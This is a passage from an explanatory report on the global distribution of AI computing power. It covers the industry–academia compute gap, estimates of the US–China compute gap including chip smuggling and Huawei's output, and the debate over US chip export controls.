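The difference is greatest for compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly three times what OpenAI used. Google DeepMind alone is roughly level with OpenAI. About half of Google's machine learning compute goes to its cloud business, whose customers include Anthropic, so a table that listed everything Google owns beside everything Anthropic uses would count some chips twice. The Google DeepMind figure is better for comparing developers, despite its wide range.

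### The case for public compute and outside scrutiny

Brookings uses the figures on industry's lead to argue that governments should give universities the means to work on advanced AI. Basic research and applications overlap in AI, so universities can't do only the first and leave the second to companies. Google's researchers invented the Transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT, as basic research, and companies put it into their models almost immediately. If only companies can afford such work, they set the direction of the field, and they may neglect research that benefits the public but doesn't make money.

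Brookings also argues that academics will find it harder to explain failures in companies' AI systems, or offer alternatives, without access to those systems or the resources to build their own. In 2018, for example, Joy Buolamwini, an academic, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, showed that commercial facial recognition systems had gender and racial biases. Brookings recommends public computing platforms and datasets, funding to keep researchers at universities, easier immigration for specialists and access for outside auditors.

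There is some evidence that universities lack compute and that industry's lead reduces openness. Canada's national research computing platform could meet only 20% of academic demand for the chips used to train models. Besiroglu and colleagues examined 94 conference papers that introduced new models and estimated that academic teams released their code about 81% of the time, compared with about 49% for company teams.

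One reply is that public funding on the proposed scale can't close the gap. The planned National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a US program to give researchers computing power and data, would cost $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year. That annual amount is less than the estimated cost of training Grok 4, and OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Brookings itself calls the proposed funding modest. The proposal makes more sense as a way to study large models than to build competitors. Besiroglu and colleagues likewise want public compute to go first to work that companies are likely to neglect, such as safety, interpretability (explaining how models reach their outputs) and models for neglected diseases.

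Universities are short of researchers and engineers as well as compute, and a grant of computing time would not fix the staff shortage. Companies hired nearly 70% of new AI PhDs in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004, and few university groups employ the engineers needed to run thousands of chips together.

Another reply is that useful research doesn't always require a huge training run. Stanford HAI reports that Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to careful selection of its training data. Researchers can also study models that companies have already trained. After Google released its language model BERT in 2018, the number of papers about it at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021. But such research depends on what companies release, and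 developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025.

Access to models therefore matters more for outside scrutiny than matching companies' compute. Besiroglu and colleagues recommend independent audits and "structured access", in which a developer lets approved researchers test a model under controlled conditions without handing it over. Neither requires a university to train a comparable model. Besiroglu and colleagues do not settle how to choose the researchers fairly, prevent misuse, or protect companies' intellectual property without blocking thorough research.

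## Estimating the US–China gap in computing power

A comparison of American and Chinese computing power can be based on where AI chips are, who owns them, who uses them, or how much compute goes into a single model. The first three can assign the same chips to different countries. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes how Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, installed Nvidia servers in Southeast Asian data centers and rented them to Alibaba. A count by location assigns those chips to Malaysia or its neighbors, a count by owner to Singapore, and a count by user to China. None of these counts measures how much compute Alibaba used to train any one model.

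Three published estimates of national shares draw on Epoch AI's data. They put the American lead at about five, seven or 14 times.

| Estimate | What it measures | US | China | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known clusters | Location of large systems on public record | 75% | 15% | 2025 |
| Chip owners | Nationality of the owner | Over 70%, for five companies alone | Just over 5% | April 2026 |
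| Chip imports | Country where chips ended up | 72% | About 10% | October 2026 |

### Clusters, owners and customs records

The cluster figures come from Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They searched company announcements, existing lists of supercomputers and Epoch AI's model records for systems with at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. They then looked up each system's chips, owner and location. The roughly 500 systems they found, from 2019 to early 2025, make up only 10–20% of the world's AI computing capacity.

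The researchers believe the distribution is still broadly representative, but the dataset includes only systems that someone has publicized. Google says little about where it deploys its own chips, which would lower the measured American share, while Chinese secrecy would lower China's.

The Federal Reserve (2026) uses the cluster data, extended to July 2025, and says the Chinese figures should be treated as lower-bound estimates because they cover only verified systems. It leaves China out of a companion chart of clusters planned through 2030 for lack of information. The figures are a lower bound on the amount of compute in China, since finding another cluster can only raise that amount, but not on China's share of the world total, because the data also omit many American clusters. The two later estimates, which don't depend on finding individual sites, both put China's share below 15%.

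The ownership estimate starts from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which adds up chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, using earnings reports, analysts' estimates and press coverage. Most of its 90% intervals span about a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) then divides the chips among owners, using company disclosures, capital spending and further estimates from analysts. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned over 70% of the world's AI compute. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the top American owners, and their share had been falling.

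That 5% excludes smuggled chips, any compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, and chips from Huawei's smaller Chinese rivals, such as Cambricon. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for 80% of China's domestic AI compute production, so including its rivals would probably add less than one percentage point.

Customs records show where chips were sent, regardless of who owns them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. These shares combine trade data with domestic production, so the Chinese figure includes chips made in China.

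This method is vulnerable to misreported shipments and disagreements between countries' records. According to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The discrepancy is consistent with a smuggling route worth more than $3 billion. It also suggests that some smuggled chips appear in Chinese import records. If so, the 10% customs share may already include them, and adding a smuggling estimate could count them twice, a problem the ownership share doesn't have.

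### Adding smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The estimate combines two calculations, one from each end of the trade.

Epoch AI starts its estimate of diverted chips with indictments and investigative reporting about chips that left legitimate supply chains. The listed cases total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Almost 90% of these come from two cases, one involving servers made by Supermicro and the other involving chips that Nvidia could not find when it audited Megaspeed. Epoch AI discounts the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then scales the total up to account for undetected smuggling, with a central assumption that a quarter has been detected. The median estimate is 530,000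 H100-equivalents.

The resale calculation multiplies the number of gray-market vendors in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The median estimate, which also allows for buyers who bypass the vendors, is 700,000 chips.

The similar medians are only weak confirmation. The ranges are very wide (180,000 to 1.6 million for diversion and 230,000 to 2.3 million for resale), and several cases appear in both estimates. The detection rate is mostly guesswork. Epoch AI based it partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and let it vary from 10% to 80%.

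The evidence since April is mixed. Grunewald reports that Nvidia now says it has located "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips, which would remove most or all of the second-largest case. But Grunewald also cites reporting that shipments arranged with a Megaspeed executive's help moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. It is unclear how many of these chips Megaspeed itself bought, and Megaspeed denies smuggling.

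*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 smuggled chips for 2024 and 2025, close to Epoch AI's median of 466,000 chips. In H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's estimate is about 660,000, because many of the chips are newer and faster than the H100. A comparison with a world total in H100-equivalents requires the larger number.

Nvidia sold the smuggled chips before anyone diverted them, so the world total already includes them and only the owner changes. China's share is therefore 5% plus the smuggled amount divided by the world total. OpenAI's compute offers one way to estimate that total. If its 1.7 million H100-equivalents were about a tenth of the world's, the total was about 17 million:

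5% + (0.66 million ÷ 17 million) ≈ 5% + 3.9% ≈ 9%.

Epoch AI's direct estimates are similar. It puts cumulative sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It estimates that about 16 million of these were in operation if chips take one quarter to install, or 12 million if they take two.

| World total (million H100-equivalents) | What it counts | Smuggled chips, median | China's share with them |
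|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Chips sold | 3.3% | 8.3% |
| 17 | Implied by OpenAI's share | 3.9% | 8.9% |
| 16 | Chips operating, one-quarter delay | 4.1% | 9.1% |
| 12 | Chips operating, two-quarter delay | 5.5% | 10.5% |

The 20 million total is the best match for the original 5%, because both are based on chips sold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a lower total of more than 15 million in early 2026, but Epoch AI has since raised it.

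The 5% figure may be slightly low. Epoch AI says the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in its list of cases equal a quarter of what China had acquired legally or made itself. That implies a legal stock of about 1.2 million, or 6% of the world total, and a share of 9.3% including smuggled chips. About 9% is a reasonable central estimate of the combined share whether the legal share is 5% or 6%.

Uncertainty about smuggling affects the estimate of China's share more than the choice of total does. If the total is 20 million, China's share could be anywhere from 6.5% to 13%. Even at 13%, the five American companies would own more than five times as much computing power as China.

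Claims about how much compute Chinese developers use should also include rented compute, which is counted separately. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report citing the South China Morning Post, puts Chinese remote access to foreign cloud computing at 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is nearly as large as China's entire legal stock at the end of 2025. Such rentals are generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its parent company has its headquarters in China. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute, which a count of only the chips Chinese companies legally own could miss.

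### Horinger and Huawei's output

National totals don't show whether a country has any single site large enough for a frontier training run. Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centers. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it held 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026, with 170 megawatts of power for its computing equipment and a capital cost of $6.4 billion.

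Analysts used satellite images of spinning cooling fans, water vapor and parked cars to judge when each building began operating. They estimated each building's power from its cooling equipment, and its compute from the efficiency of the chips Huawei had available. They can't tell from the images which chips are inside or how full the racks are. For rack occupancy, Epoch AI relies on a reported rate of about 76% for the surrounding development zone.

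In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that the campus is roughly 7% the size of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That implies about 1.2 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2. Epoch AI's trends page gives 1.5 million for the largest known data center, which would make Horinger about 5% of its size. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will have 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, or about 12% of the 1.2 million implied for Colossus 2 today. A developer could still combine several sites for one training run, so Horinger's size doesn't limit how large a Chinese model can be.

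Annual production indicates how quickly China could catch up using its own chips. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are on average nearly seven times as powerful on paper, so its output would provide the computing capacity of 23 million H100s, compared with 880,000 for Huawei's. Huawei would therefore produce under 4% as much capacity as Nvidia, or 6% at the extremes of the forecast most favorable to Huawei.

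The bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 will use a slower type of memory that China can also make, and the rest depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then relied only on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output in 2028 would be about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 1% of Nvidia's.

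Nvidia's advantage is smaller in memory bandwidth, which often limits how fast a chip can run a trained model. By that measure, Huawei's output of chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory would be 3.2% of Nvidia's output in 2028. But Huawei's software is less mature, so its chips probably achieve a smaller share of their rated performance than Nvidia's do.

In July 2025, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cited a target of 400,000 Huawei Ascend chips for that year and said actual production might fall short. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made 800,000. Huawei is forecast to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. Even twice that would be less than a tenth of Nvidia's output that year, but the forecast amount equals almost three-quarters of China's legal stock a year earlier.

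### Training compute in Chinese models

The oldest estimate compares individual models most directly. Using a database snapshot from January 7, 2025, Epoch AI tracked the ten largest models by training compute from developers based in China and the ten largest from everywhere else, then kept those that work with language. Since late 2021, training compute had grown 2.9-fold a year in China and 4.8-fold elsewhere. At the Chinese growth rate, China's models would have taken about two years to match the training compute the other group had already reached, which implies a roughly eightfold gap.

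If both rates had continued, the gap would have widened by about two-thirds each year. But the rates depend on the method. When Epoch AI tracked only the largest model in each group, it found annual growth of 3.1-fold in China and 4.2-fold elsewhere, which would have widened the gap by about a third each year. Eleven of the compute figures, including those for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were estimated from benchmark scores. The 4.8-fold rate covers the whole world outside China, so the data don't support quoting it as the American rate.

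These growth rates can't describe the models of 2026. Updating them would be difficult because leading American developers have stopped disclosing the inputs.

### The dispute over export controls

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it began requiring licenses for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the rules, but it lifted that restriction in July. In December it allowed sales of the more powerful H200. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, describes a choice between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them robustly, with a middle path more likely than either.

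Different arguments about the export controls need different evidence. How much AI China could train or run today depends on the chips it has and those it rents. Whether Huawei can replace Nvidia depends on how many chips Huawei can make each year. Showing whether the controls push Chinese developers toward Huawei requires separate evidence about which chips they use and which ones Beijing lets them buy.

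Supporters of the export controls base their case mainly on how many chips China can produce. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The exports could help Chinese developers close the gap with the leading American models and build data centers abroad that compete with American ones. An H200 counts as about one H100-equivalent, so three million would more than triple China's legal stock at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's forecast that Huawei will produce about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 supports the comparison.

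The Council also claims that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. That doesn't fit Epoch AI's main forecast, because a hundred times 880,000 is 88 million, close to the total output Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028. The claim makes sense only if the starting figure is much lower, such as the number of chips Huawei could make in 2026 with Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone.

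One reply to supporters is that the controls deny China less than they appear to, if almost half of its compute comes from smuggling and remote access. Chinese models have also trailed American ones by only seven months on average. But leaks can equally be a reason to enforce the rules better, for example by checking where chips are, which Tavenner discusses. Smuggled chips also cost their buyers more, since resale prices in China can be 1.5 to two times the manufacturer's. And the seven-month lag is weak evidence about the controls' effect without an estimate of what the lag would have been without them.

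The main argument against the controls is that they speed up China's shift to domestic chips. When Nvidia chips are scarce, Chinese developers have more reason to adapt their models to Huawei's. In doing so they find faults in Huawei's software, and fixing those faults makes the chips more attractive to other developers. Epoch AI says Huawei could plausibly improve through this feedback loop, and notes that Nvidia built its software advantage in much the same way.

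The shift to Chinese chips appears to have begun. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to power training. In September 2026, DeepSeek released versions of its main programming tools for Huawei's chips. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to rely primarily on Huawei's technology by 2028 or even 2027.

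The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, replies that Beijing will create demand for Huawei's chips whatever Washington does, so American sales would barely slow Huawei's growth. Later events support this. China restricted imports of the H20 after the United States lifted its own restriction. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 have entered mainland China. Huawei doesn't appear to be short of customers either. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the company has put off selling its AI chips abroad.

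Another reply is that Chinese developers still prefer American hardware. Blablová and Rahman found that developers had trained over 90% of 130 notable Chinese language models on Western chips. Those models date from 2017 to 2024, so the finding doesn't rule out a more recent shift to Chinese chips. DeepSeek's later failure to train its R2 model on Huawei chips is stronger evidence. The company could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

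The two sides are partly arguing about different controls. The substitution argument concerns limits on selling finished chips, which give Chinese developers a reason to switch to domestic ones. Huawei's low output is largely due to separate limits on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment. Washington could allow more chip sales and still restrict the equipment Huawei's suppliers need. IFP wants to tighten both kinds of control. For the short term, it wants to restrict powerful chips, and for the long term, to bar exports of the lithography machines that Chinese chipmakers use. Even if the substitution argument is right about chip sales, it is not a reason to relax the equipment controls unless they too are speeding up the development of Chinese replacements.
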